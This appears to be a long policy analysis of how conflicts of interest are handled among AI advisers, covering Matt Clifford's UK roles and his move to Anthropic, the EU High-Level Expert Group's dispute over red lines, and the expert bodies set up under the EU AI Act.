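Clifford and DSIT's permanent secretary agreed conditions for the adviser post, and the British government calls such conditions mitigations. They applied to investments in AI applications, model training, AI safety tools, digital skills, computing and digital infrastructure. During the appointment he could not make new investments in these fields, change the size of his shareholdings without permission or take part in decisions to buy or sell. He also had to stay out of all public procurement decisions and get the permanent secretary's agreement before taking any new job.

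Clifford's terms repeated the code's rule that an appointee must leave discussions in which he has a financial interest. Taken literally, this would have left him little to advise on, so in practice the department relied on freezing his investments. A freeze stops an adviser from using inside knowledge to buy shares before a policy becomes public. But Clifford kept the shares he already owned, so he still had a reason to favour policies that would make AI start-ups more valuable.

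DSIT asked Clifford to sell only one holding, Faculty, the AI consultancy in which Hogarth had also held shares. It gave him six months to try to find a buyer, under a price cap like Hogarth's. The department recorded the sale on 24 February 2025, six weeks after his appointment, but did not publish the price or name the buyer. The price cap did not address his ownership of the shares while he wrote the Action Plan.

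The terms also barred him, for ten weeks after he left, from making investment decisions at Entrepreneurs First or advising its AI companies, unless the permanent secretary confirmed in writing that he had no commercially valuable confidential information about the field. If he left on 31 July 2025, the restriction ended on 9 October. He also had to discuss with the permanent secretary what non-public information he held and how it might affect his future investments. These terms were written for a return to investing and did not restrict him from joining an AI company.

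DSIT did not expect Matt Clifford's role as ARIA chair to conflict with his adviser role. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023) records that board members' personal shareholdings "have been disclosed but not published". The January 2026 version, *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026), has the same note and still lists Clifford as the prime minister's adviser, a job he had left five months earlier. By 2026, anyone who wanted to know what shares ARIA's chair owned would have had to rely on DSIT's year-old list for a different post.

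### From 31 July to 6 November 2026

Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, and assessed whether he could stay at ARIA while working for an AI company. During August, the department's interim permanent secretary agreed that Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and that safeguards would prevent ARIA's information from giving the company an advantage. The science minister, McDonald (2026), later set out these dates in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee.

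Clifford's first full term as chair probably ended in August, since he later said he had completed it that month. The government must then have reappointed him, extended his term or let him continue without a new one while officials were still assessing the conflict. McDonald does not mention this in the letter, although either side could most easily have ended the arrangement when the term expired.

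Anthropic announced Clifford's appointment on 2 September. He became managing director for international affairs, in a policy and global affairs team of 70, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. Chemistry World reported in *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* that the job was full-time, and he planned to remain ARIA chair. Anthropic said the two roles would not conflict, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*.

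Onwurah disagreed. On Friday 4 September she wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that Clifford's plan to chair a body that invests public money in research, much of it involving AI, created "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford decided to resign that Sunday and announced it on Monday 7 September, saying he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. At the request of Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, he agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

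The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced Clifford out, while he presented the resignation as his own choice. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) finds that the facts fit either account. The dates favour the Guardian's. The department had known about the job for almost five weeks and had approved it, and Clifford had said that he would stay. The main change between the announcement and his decision to go was that other people had found out and objected. They objected to the arrangement itself, and nobody seems to have shown that he misused his position.

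#### Could he have stayed?

The case for letting Clifford stay is stronger than his quick departure suggests. Under DSIT and ARIA's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), people with technical expertise decide which projects to fund, and ministers have no say. The chair is non-executive and does not choose projects either. Other board members also worked in industry. Max Jaderberg is president of Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, and Kate Bingham is a biotechnology investor. ARIA presumably handled their interests through recusal, and most of its programmes have nothing to do with Anthropic.

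Besides voting on programmes, the chair leads the board, sets its priorities and appoints the chief executive. He must also make sure that ARIA has a robust conflict-of-interest policy. The agreement gives him at least two meetings a year with the secretary of state, and the board normally communicates with the minister through him. Anthropic had hired Clifford to manage its relations with governments, and chairing ARIA gave him regular access to one of them. He could recuse himself from a grant decision on an agenda, but a meeting with the minister about ARIA's performance could not go ahead without him.

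The government had stronger options. The secretary of state can remove ARIA's chair on any grounds he considers appropriate and make regulations on how the agency handles conflicts of interest. McDonald's letter does not say whether anyone considered either in August.

### Checking the conditions for the last two months

McDonald's letter listed a new set of five conditions for the transition, which the interim permanent secretary had also agreed. ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on any use of them. An outsider could have checked only parts of the third and fourth conditions.

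| Condition until 6 November | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Clifford recuses himself from discussions and decisions that could bring Anthropic a disproportionate benefit | Not without board records. "Disproportionate" also leaves room for decisions that help all AI developers |
| He does not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and ARIA limits what it shares | No. Nobody can observe what he remembers or mentions in conversation |
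| ARIA agrees no partnerships with Anthropic, and he sees no papers about possible ones | Partly. ARIA publishes the recipients of its programme funding, but a partnership without funding might not show up, and his papers are private |
| He does not use the chair to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile | Partly. Anyone can follow his speeches and posts, but not his private meetings |
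| He considers whether Anthropic's public positions conflict with his duties as chair, and raises any concerns | No. Anthropic's positions are public, but only he knows whether he considered them |

ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so it does not have to release its minutes or recusal records on request. The Act does cover the department, and the framework agreement allows it to disclose information it holds about ARIA. A journalist could therefore request the fortnightly reports from the department, which might withhold parts of them. Neither the reports nor the August assessment appears to be public.

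The third condition, the ban on partnerships, is the strongest because it forbids an outcome that others could observe. If ARIA had announced a joint project with Anthropic in October, the breach would have been public. The conditions that depend on Clifford's own judgement could fail without leaving evidence. The ban was also brief, so a deal under discussion in October could have been signed on 7 November.

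The department was better placed than an outsider to find problems. It could compare the fortnightly reports with ARIA's agendas and question the chief executive, who had to make sure the whole board knew about the arrangements. But it had also approved the plan that collapsed in September, so it had some reason not to find problems.

### What the committee asked and what the minister answered

In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government four questions about ARIA and requested a reply by 18 September. McDonald replied that day.

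Onwurah asked what safeguards protected confidence in ARIA's independence. McDonald answered this question most fully, with the five conditions and the fortnightly reports. Onwurah also asked what protected the commercially valuable information that passes through the agency. The second condition covers this, at least on paper.

She also asked what "specific conflicts-of-interest assessment" officials had carried out before agreeing that Clifford could keep the chair, and got a less detailed answer. McDonald wrote that they had made an assessment in line with the code of conduct, and he gave the job title of the official who had agreed the result. He did not enclose the assessment or explain why officials had thought the two jobs compatible.

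Onwurah also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal, but McDonald did not answer. The question was a good one, because the government had accepted that a full-time executive at a leading AI company could chair a public body that funds AI research. If that conflict was manageable, it is hard to think of one that would not be, short of the chair awarding a grant to his own employer. With an answer, future chairs and the officials who appoint them would have known where the limit was.

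In Bovens's terms, the committee acted as a forum. It demanded an explanation, its chair passed judgement, and Clifford suffered a consequence, although the committee had no power to dismiss him. It did this in two days because the announcement had given it something to judge. The committee had learned much less about the conduct of the officials who approved the plan. McDonald said he was confident in the current mitigations, but he had asked his officials to look at ways to strengthen the new department's handling of conflicts of interest.

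### Jobs after public service

No public body had to approve Clifford's move to Anthropic. Former ministers and civil servants come under the Business Appointment Rules, which can delay a new job or attach conditions to it. The UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests* (2024) applies to civil servants at every grade and tells agencies like ARIA to have their own procedures for outside interests. Direct appointees are not civil servants, so an official who had drafted the Action Plan for Clifford would have faced more checks on a move to an AI company than he did.

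Several weaker rules did apply to him:

- As a former adviser, he had a lasting duty to keep government information confidential. The ten-week restriction on investment work had ended almost 11 months before he joined Anthropic.
- As a serving chair, he had to tell the department about a new job in advance and give it a chance to comment. The code does not require the department's consent.
- On leaving ARIA, he had to follow its own rules on later employment. The code says that each public body should have some, and the framework agreement refers to the board's rules on business appointments without giving their content.

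Clifford's terms as the prime minister's adviser were stricter because they required the permanent secretary's agreement to any new job. They lapsed when he left the post.

Rishi Sunak's move to the same company shows what a formal review adds. Sunak needed official advice before he became a senior adviser to Anthropic, and the government published it as *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. He had been without access to government information for 14 months, and the Cabinet Office knew of nothing specific that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage. The letter nevertheless said it was hard to show that all his knowledge was out of date, and it gave weight to his assurance that he would not advise on specific UK policy matters.

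Clifford joined Anthropic 13 months after he stopped advising Starmer, so reviewers might have been just as relaxed about what he had learned in Downing Street. They would have been more concerned that he still chaired a public agency, which gave him some current information, and that his new job covered governments outside North America, including Britain's. That job would have made it harder for him to promise to stay away from UK policy.

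The comparison is also limited because Sunak had been prime minister and had seen secrets from every department, while Clifford was an unpaid adviser for half a year. Applying the same rules to all part-time government advisers would put some experts off, and a long ban on working in AI would make little sense for people whom ministers choose because they work in AI. A published letter like Sunak's would restrict an adviser much less than a ban, and it would have let Onwurah's committee see what officials thought before Clifford started work.

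### Changes to the appointment rules

The government began changing the rules on direct appointments before Clifford joined Anthropic. The Cabinet Office minister Thomas-Symonds (2025), in *Ministers*, told MPs that on 30 October 2025 the government had published its guidance to departments for the first time, replacing the internal desk note. A website collecting announcements of these appointments opened in December (Thomas-Symonds 2026, *Ministers*). When an MP asked whether departments had a deadline for adding their appointees, Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Government Departments*, replied that publication was the departments' responsibility.

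The current version, the UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (June 2026), sorts appointments into two tiers by risk. An adviser like Clifford would almost certainly be in Tier 1, which covers high-profile policy areas and roles unusually close to ministers. A Tier 1 candidate must formally declare any interests before the appointment and discuss any conflicts with a senior official, who records the outcome. The permanent secretary then sends the secretary of state a written summary of the risks. Departments must publish the terms of reference and should announce the time commitment, the length of the appointment and any pay.

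If these rules had applied in July 2024, officials would have had to question Clifford about Entrepreneurs First and Hakluyt Capital before he began the review, and would have had a record of his answers. Under the desk note, he could fill in the formal declaration after the minister had confirmed the appointment.

In another respect, the new guidance is weaker because it drops the desk note's instruction that officials not let an appointment proceed unless they were content about conflicts of interest. The permanent secretary now gives the minister an assessment, and the minister decides whether the conflicts are manageable. This may only describe existing practice, since few officials would have blocked the prime minister's choice. But officials who object can no longer cite that rule and can only offer advice.

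The guidance also leaves the department to decide whether to publish an adviser's interests, as in Clifford's case. Under its model letter of appointment, the adviser must declare all financial interests to the department, which "will determine whether any interests should be published". DSIT could therefore make the same decision about the Entrepreneurs First portfolio again. Apart from the duty of confidentiality, the model letter has no clause on later jobs, so it omits the ten-week restriction that DSIT wrote into Clifford's terms.

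Parliament's access to direct appointees remains uncertain. In January 2026 an MP asked the government to make it a policy that select committees could question them in person. Thomas-Symonds referred to the published guidance, which makes the appointing minister accountable to Parliament for the appointment and does not mention hearings with the adviser. Onwurah's committee was able to question Clifford in 2025 because he chaired ARIA. None of these reforms covers the ARIA chair, who holds a statutory office and is not a direct appointee. By early December 2026 the department had published no result from its own review of its conflict-of-interest procedures.

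## The EU High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2018–2020

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, chose its AI advisers more openly than Britain chose Matt Clifford, whom a minister picked to write the country's AI plan. In March 2018 the Commission invited applications for a High-Level Expert Group on AI, and by June it had appointed 52 members. It asked them for ethics guidelines for people who build and use AI, and for recommendations to governments on policy and investment. Half the members came from industry. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who sat on the group, said that industry members had forced it to drop a list of banned uses from the guidelines. EU law now bans some of those uses.

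### The rules for expert groups

In a letter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that about 660 expert groups advised it. The Commission had tightened its rules for these groups in 2016, during an inquiry by the Ombudsman, who concluded that the new system was more robust and transparent.

The European Commission's *Establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) allows three kinds of member from outside government.

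| Member | Speaks for | Must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Individual in a personal capacity | Themselves, in the public interest | Their interests, on a form that the Commission publishes |
| Individual for a common interest | A view that several organisations share | No personal interests, but they or their employer must join the EU's register of lobbyists |
| Organisation | Itself, through someone it nominates | No personal interests, but it must join the register of lobbyists |

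Applicants to the AI group had to declare their jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and research funding from the previous five years on a form attached to the European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*. This included funding for their institution, even if none of it reached them personally. They also had to list any stake above €10,000 in a company with an interest in the group's work.

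Officials in the unit that ran the group assessed these forms. If the adviser with an $8 million stake in an AI start-up had applied, they could have rejected her, kept her out of discussions about chips, or appointed her to represent start-ups that rent chips. The last option would have removed the formal conflict without changing what she owned. American auditors criticised agencies for much the same practice in 2004. The European version is better because the public register would have shown whose interest she represented, though not how much she stood to gain.

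### Who sat on the group

The Commission had planned for up to 30 members, who would serve unpaid for two years and meet four to seven times a year. The Commission's digital department provided the secretariat and, on the group's recommendation, chose Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, as chair.

Counts of the membership differ, partly because the Commission replaced people who left. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 52 members who had worked on the guidelines. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) gives 56, which probably includes replacements. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, told the European Parliament that the final membership was 50 (Breton, 2022).

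| Count | Total | Industry | Academia | Civil society | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klöver and Fanta | 52 | 26 | Not counted | 10 | Not counted |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| Breton | 50 | 23 | 17 | 6 | 4 |

Industry held 46% to 50% of the seats, depending on the count. Klöver and Fanta found only four ethics experts in the group. They also noted that the software company SAP had three links to it: an employee, the trade association DigitalEurope, and Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

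According to EUobserver, internal documents showed that the Commission had first planned for more civil society members and fewer from companies. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only after one of its member unions gave one up. Breton defended the balance by saying that the group had to advise on investment as well as ethics, and so needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. That argument is reasonable for the second report but less convincing for guidelines on what companies should not do.

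The *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* required a simple majority, 27 of the 52 members, to pass a text by vote. The 26 members from industry could therefore have blocked a text together but not passed one on their own. Members on the losing side could attach their reasons to the report. But consensus was the preferred method under the rules, and when a group decides by consensus, a threat to leave can matter more than a vote.

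The work took more time than the planned number of meetings suggests. The group published a draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018, six months after it started, and received more than 500 comments. It published the final version on 8 April 2019 and its policy recommendations in June. Companies and trade associations could make this work part of a paid representative's job, but a small charity had to find the time elsewhere. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat on the group, wrote that civil society would need extra resources to take part properly in testing the guidelines.

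#### Members' interests

At least nine of the academics and civil society members worked at institutions with funding from large technology companies, according to EUobserver. Google and Microsoft funded the philosopher Luciano Floridi's Oxford laboratory. Andrea Renda held a chair at the College of Europe that Google funded throughout his time on the group. Both said the money had not influenced them, and Renda added that Google had no part in choosing him.

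The funding doesn't predict members' positions well. Access Now also took money from technology companies, yet it pushed for bans. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, told EUobserver that companies need not change anyone's mind, because academics who are critical of them are less likely to apply for company-funded posts. A declaration form would disclose the funding but would not show which academics had never applied.

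Breton said that the Commission had scrutinised the declarations of interests of members who served in a personal capacity. Outsiders could not check this because the Commission refused a request for the declarations, saying that they contained personal data. In its call for applications, the Commission had promised to publish them, but only while the person remained a member. If the request came after the group had finished, the refusal may have been consistent with that promise, but it still prevented outsiders from checking the advisers' interests once their advice had started to matter.

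### The red lines

The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to list uses of AI that Europe should never allow, which they called red lines. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, the automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide the fact that they are AI.

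Metzinger told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä then instructed him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. He said industry members had threatened to quit the group unless the word was removed. By the December draft, the listed uses had become examples of "critical concerns", according to *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021). The 500 people who commented on the draft therefore never saw the red lines as the two men had proposed them.

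Metzinger (2019) objected before the guidelines were final, writing in slides for an event at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019 that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that industry dominated the text. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC supported his account, telling Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, had made sure that the term "red lines" disappeared.

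Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. In DIGITALEUROPE's statement *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), issued the day the guidelines came out, she called them a breakthrough by "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group". The group's deliberations were confidential, so the evidence comes mostly from members who talked to journalists, mainly those who had lost the argument. But two of them described the same pressure, and nobody seems to have denied it publicly.

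Google's representative proposed copying part of Google's own AI principles into the guidelines, and the other members refused. Metzinger lost a second argument, this time to fellow academics. He and others had written a section on long-term risks, including the possibility that AI systems might become intelligent enough to escape human control. Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw if it stayed, according to Klöver and Fanta. The final text reduced the section to a footnote recording that some members took such risks seriously while many others thought them unrealistic. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, confirmed the split. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the same disagreement among people who commented on the draft.

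On both occasions, members got their way by threatening to leave. The Commission wanted a text that industry, academics and campaigners had all endorsed, so any member whose resignation would have spoiled that endorsement had something close to a veto. Metzinger could have resigned too, but losing one philosopher would probably have hurt the Commission less than losing the companies it wanted to adopt the guidelines.

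### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger criticised the guidelines in the newspaper *Tagesspiegel* as soon as they appeared. He called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world, according to extracts reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He accused companies of "ethics washing", which he told Times Higher Education meant cultivating debates about ethics to delay or avoid regulation.

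Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had helped Metzinger draft text that the group left out, agreed with him in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), an academic article, uses the group as a striking example of ethics washing, but takes its account of what happened from Metzinger. Molavi (2019) questioned the group's diversity and argued that Europe needed enforceable law and effective red lines.

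The testimony that industry members weakened the guidelines is fairly strong, but the charge that they did so to delay regulation is harder to establish. In its favour, the group had paused its work on legal recommendations in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, and DigitalEurope saw little need for stricter laws. But the recommendations still came out in summer 2019, as originally scheduled. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) also stated that the guidelines were not intended to replace or deter regulation.

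There is also a more innocent reason to leave bans out of the guidelines. The guidelines were voluntary advice for developers, as Smuha explained, while the second report was for the EU institutions and national governments, which can pass laws. A ban that nobody can enforce might do little good. This explanation would be more convincing if the members who objected had asked to move the red lines to the second report, but by Metzinger's account they wanted the term removed.

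### What reached the AI Act

The group's second report, published less than three months after the guidelines, returned to the idea of a ban. It contained 33 recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. ALLAI, an organisation whose founders sat on the group, lists a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale first among the report's highlights in its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. Access Now welcomed that proposal and the call for criteria for red lines, but complained that the report's main aim was to spread AI as fast as possible. Metzinger and Access Now's Fanny Hidvegi publicly condemned the report, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019).

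*Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), an academic survey, said the second report might weaken the charge of ethics washing, but still called the omission of the red lines from the guidelines significant. It was also unclear whether the Commission would act. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed binding rules for risky uses of AI but no list of banned uses. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

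The Commission's proposal for an AI Act, published in April 2021, did contain bans. The table shows what became of the four red lines from Metzinger and Bergmann's list in the Act that the EU adopted in 2024.

| Red line | 2019 guidelines | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Critical concern | Banned for public authorities if it leads to unfair treatment | Ban extended to companies |
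| Identifying people by their faces | Critical concern | Police may not do it live in public places, with exceptions | Similar ban, plus one on untargeted scraping of images to build face databases |
| AI that hides what it is | Critical concern | Must usually disclose that it is AI | Must usually disclose that it is AI |
| Autonomous weapons | Critical concern | Military AI outside the law | Military AI outside the law |

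Only citizen scoring ended up close to fully banned. Commission officials narrowed the ban on face recognition to one kind of police use and turned the ban on hidden AI into a duty to disclose. They also added bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's age or disability. Parliament and national governments later added others, including one on emotion recognition at work and in schools. The bans took effect in February 2025, almost six years after the guidelines.

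#### The seven requirements

The guidelines had more influence on the rest of the Act. They set out seven requirements for AI systems: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, societal and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. After a trial with companies and other organisations, the group turned the requirements into a self-assessment checklist in July 2020.

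EUobserver counted five of the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The proposal had separate rules for oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency, and it covered non-discrimination mainly through a duty to check training data for bias. The Commission left out wellbeing, which it considered "too vague for a legal act". The other omission was presumably accountability, though the proposal did require developers to control quality and report serious incidents.

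The 2024 Act went a little further on accountability. People can complain to a regulator, and those affected by certain high-risk systems can ask for an explanation of a decision. The Act mostly encourages voluntary codes on wellbeing. Its preamble lists all seven requirements as non-binding principles.

The group had written the requirements for all AI systems. The largest change was that the Commission made them binding only for high-risk ones, such as those used in policing, education or hiring. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, gives an estimate that these make up 10–15% of all AI.

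#### How much credit the group deserves

The Commission openly built on the guidelines. It traced the rules for high-risk systems to the guidelines in the text accompanying its proposal, and officials listed them among the preparatory steps in a presentation recorded by the European Ombudsman. The group can claim less credit for the bans because, although it recommended one on scoring, campaigners, consumer groups and members of the European Parliament were also asking for bans.

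Metzinger's other lost argument shows why a later law is weak evidence of a committee's influence. The 2024 Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, and its preamble mentions loss of control as an example. These rules are close to the section that the group cut down to a footnote. But legislators added them after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and would very likely have done so without the footnote.

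The red lines had a better claim because the group eventually recommended a ban under its own name. Members who lost the argument over the guidelines could still raise it in the second report, in the press and in Parliament, where a threat to leave the group had no force. Metzinger seems to have expected this. In April 2019 he wrote that only the new Commission, due to start work after that summer, could realistically draw the red lines. That Commission proposed the bans two years later.

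Industry's victory in the dispute over the guidelines therefore harmed the public less than Metzinger feared, because red lines in a voluntary document would not have stopped anyone. Companies had more to gain from the details of the law. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that large technology firms lobbied the Commission to let developers of high-risk systems assess their own systems. The 2021 proposal allowed this for most such systems, and so does the 2024 Act.

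## Independent experts under the EU AI Act

Industry held half the seats on the High-Level Expert Group, and industry members changed its guidelines by threatening to leave. When the Commission next asked outsiders to write rules for AI, in 2024, it kept companies off the drafting team. Academics and other independent experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and companies commented on the drafts. In June 2026 the Commission appointed two permanent bodies to advise on the AI Act, again separating independent experts from companies. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, and companies have seats on the larger Advisory Forum.

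### Who wrote the code of practice

The AI Act states the duties of model developers only in general terms. According to the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers who use more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train a model must document it and have a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model could cause systemic risks, and its developer must also assess and reduce them. The code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

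The European AI Office asked for participants on 30 July 2024. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) was open to model developers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics, among others. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the online opening session, according to ELLIS Alicante's *Europe gathers global experts to draft ‘Code of Practice’ for AI* (2024).

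Independent experts could also apply to lead one of the four working groups. On 30 September the AI Office announced 13 chairs and vice-chairs, who did the drafting alongside their normal jobs. They included the AI researcher Nuria Oliver, the German copyright lawyer Alexander Peukert and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sat on the British institute's advisory board. Three members of the European Parliament had earlier questioned the timing of the process and whether its leaders would have enough international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

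The European AI Office chose the chairs partly for "independence (including absence of financial interests)", according to its *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). David Sacks, Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford could not have met that test without selling many of their investments. It is less clear how the office applied the test. No register of the chairs' interests seems to be public, so outsiders could not check them.

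It is also unclear whether the office paid the chairs. Pay would have mattered because the work took more than nine months instead of the planned seven. An unpaid chair has to live on a salary from a university or research group, which may take money from AI companies.

### The companies' workshops

Companies could not write the code, but they had more access than other participants to the people who did. The European Commission invited developers of general-purpose models to separate workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings open to everyone, because the code was mainly for them. The AI Office promised to share the minutes with all participants. It held the first workshop on 23 October 2024, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), three weeks before the first draft came out.

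The extra access was valuable because the general meetings were large. If 1,000 participants had split evenly between the four groups, each would have had about half a minute to speak in a two-hour meeting. Participants could also comment in writing within two weeks of a meeting, but this gave them no chance to answer a chair's follow-up questions.

Kai Zenner, who worked for a member of the European Parliament, and Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher and former Microsoft lobbyist, predicted in a 2024 opinion article for Euronews that the companies would dominate the drafting through their workshops, although they would not have to follow the result. They concluded that the credibility of the process depended on the independence of the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, later complained that the workshops had given large technology companies privileged access.

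There was a good reason for the workshops. A chair who wants developers to test a model for hacking ability before release needs to know how long such a test takes and who can run it, and few people outside the companies knew this in 2024. Asking those questions in front of everyone would have made companies less willing to discuss their security or unreleased models. The minutes were a compromise, but only participants received them, so it is hard for anyone else to trace a change in the text to a company's request.

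### What changed between drafts

The chairs published three drafts before the final code.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | An outline, with large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | More detail on transparency and copyright for all developers, and on safety for the few whose models could pose systemic risks |
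| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | A simpler copyright section and a standard form for documenting models; discrimination moved to an optional list |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security |

The final version required developers of the most powerful models to assess four risks in every case: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers also had to consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but had more freedom to decide which ones mattered.

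Campaign groups objected most to this change. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process in March 2025 because it thought the third draft did too little to protect access to reliable news. Organisations of authors, publishers and musicians complained that the copyright rules had become too weak.

Companies complained that the code required too much. Meta refused to sign it, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most other leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, signed all three chapters.

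These objections do not show whose side the chairs took. The copyright section became easier for companies to follow, but the code kept the duty to assess loss of control, which the 2018 group had reduced to a footnote. The chairs may also have made some of the simplifications on their own judgement, since a long list of vaguely defined risks is hard to test for.

A company that disliked the code could refuse to sign, much as members of the earlier group could threaten to resign. But this threat was weaker, because a developer that refused still had to obey the Act, without the code to show what would be enough to comply. The European Commission also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. From 2 August 2026 it could fine developers for breaking the Act.

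The companies that signed the code have kept a formal role since the chairs finished, through a Signatory Taskforce that had met four times by autumn 2026 and discussed the safety and copyright chapters. The independent experts who wrote those chapters have no comparable body, though four of the 13 (Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald) now sit on the Scientific Panel. They know well what the code was supposed to mean, but they will have to judge their own work if the AI Office asks the panel whether the code is strict enough. Rules on financial interests do not cover that conflict.

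### How the Commission chose the Scientific Panel

Article 68 of the AI Act created a panel of independent experts to help the AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Its members must be impartial and may not take instructions from anyone. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out detailed rules for the panel.

Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in a subject such as model testing, cyberattacks or measuring the computing power used in training. The Commission took applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and appointed 60 people, the maximum, on 1 June 2026. They serve for 24 months and can serve again. The members proposed the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, and the vice-chair, Nicolas Moës.

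Nationality rules limited the Commission's choice of experts. It had to take at least one suitable applicant, and no more than three, from each country in the EU and the European Economic Area, and people from those countries had to make up at least four-fifths of the panel. The Commission's published list includes 11 members from elsewhere, one short of the limit of 12. Several of them, including Bengio from Canada and Miles Brundage from the United States, are among the best-known members.

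No equivalent rule spreads members across institutions. According to the University of Cambridge, five current or former members of one Cambridge research centre, including the chair, sit on the panel. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany announced three more. Although this is not a conflict of interest, people who have worked together may share assumptions about which risks matter, and they would not have to declare those assumptions.

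### The rule against working for AI companies

During their term, panel members may not be employees of a company that provides AI systems or models, or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence". The quoted phrase gives the AI Office some discretion, which it needs because the Act's definition of a provider covers any organisation that releases an AI system under its own name, even free of charge. Without the phrase, a professor might have to leave the panel because her university had published a translation tool.

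The adviser with 2% of an AI start-up is not automatically excluded if she neither works for the company nor has a contract with it. She would have to declare the stake, as applicants to the 2018 group did, and officials could again turn her down or limit her role. But they could not appoint her as a representative instead, because everyone on the panel serves in a personal capacity. They would probably turn her down, since her $8 million stake would be relevant to much of the panel's work.

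The declaration form, like the 2018 group's, covers the past five years of work and research funding. It also asks about patents and the interests of a spouse, children and parents. Under the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), a declared interest does not by itself disqualify a candidate. The AI Office also compares applications with public information, such as candidates' publications.

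The Commission has published the members' declarations in a single document with their biographies, whereas it did not publish those of the 2018 group when asked. But it said it would take steps to keep the declarations out of search results, and it promises to publish them only while a person is on the panel. A search for a member's name and a company's name may therefore not find the declaration, and a journalist who investigates the panel's advice in 2029 may find that it has been removed. The privacy rules behind this are reasonable for family members' details, but less so for a list of past employers.

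### Ties that remain

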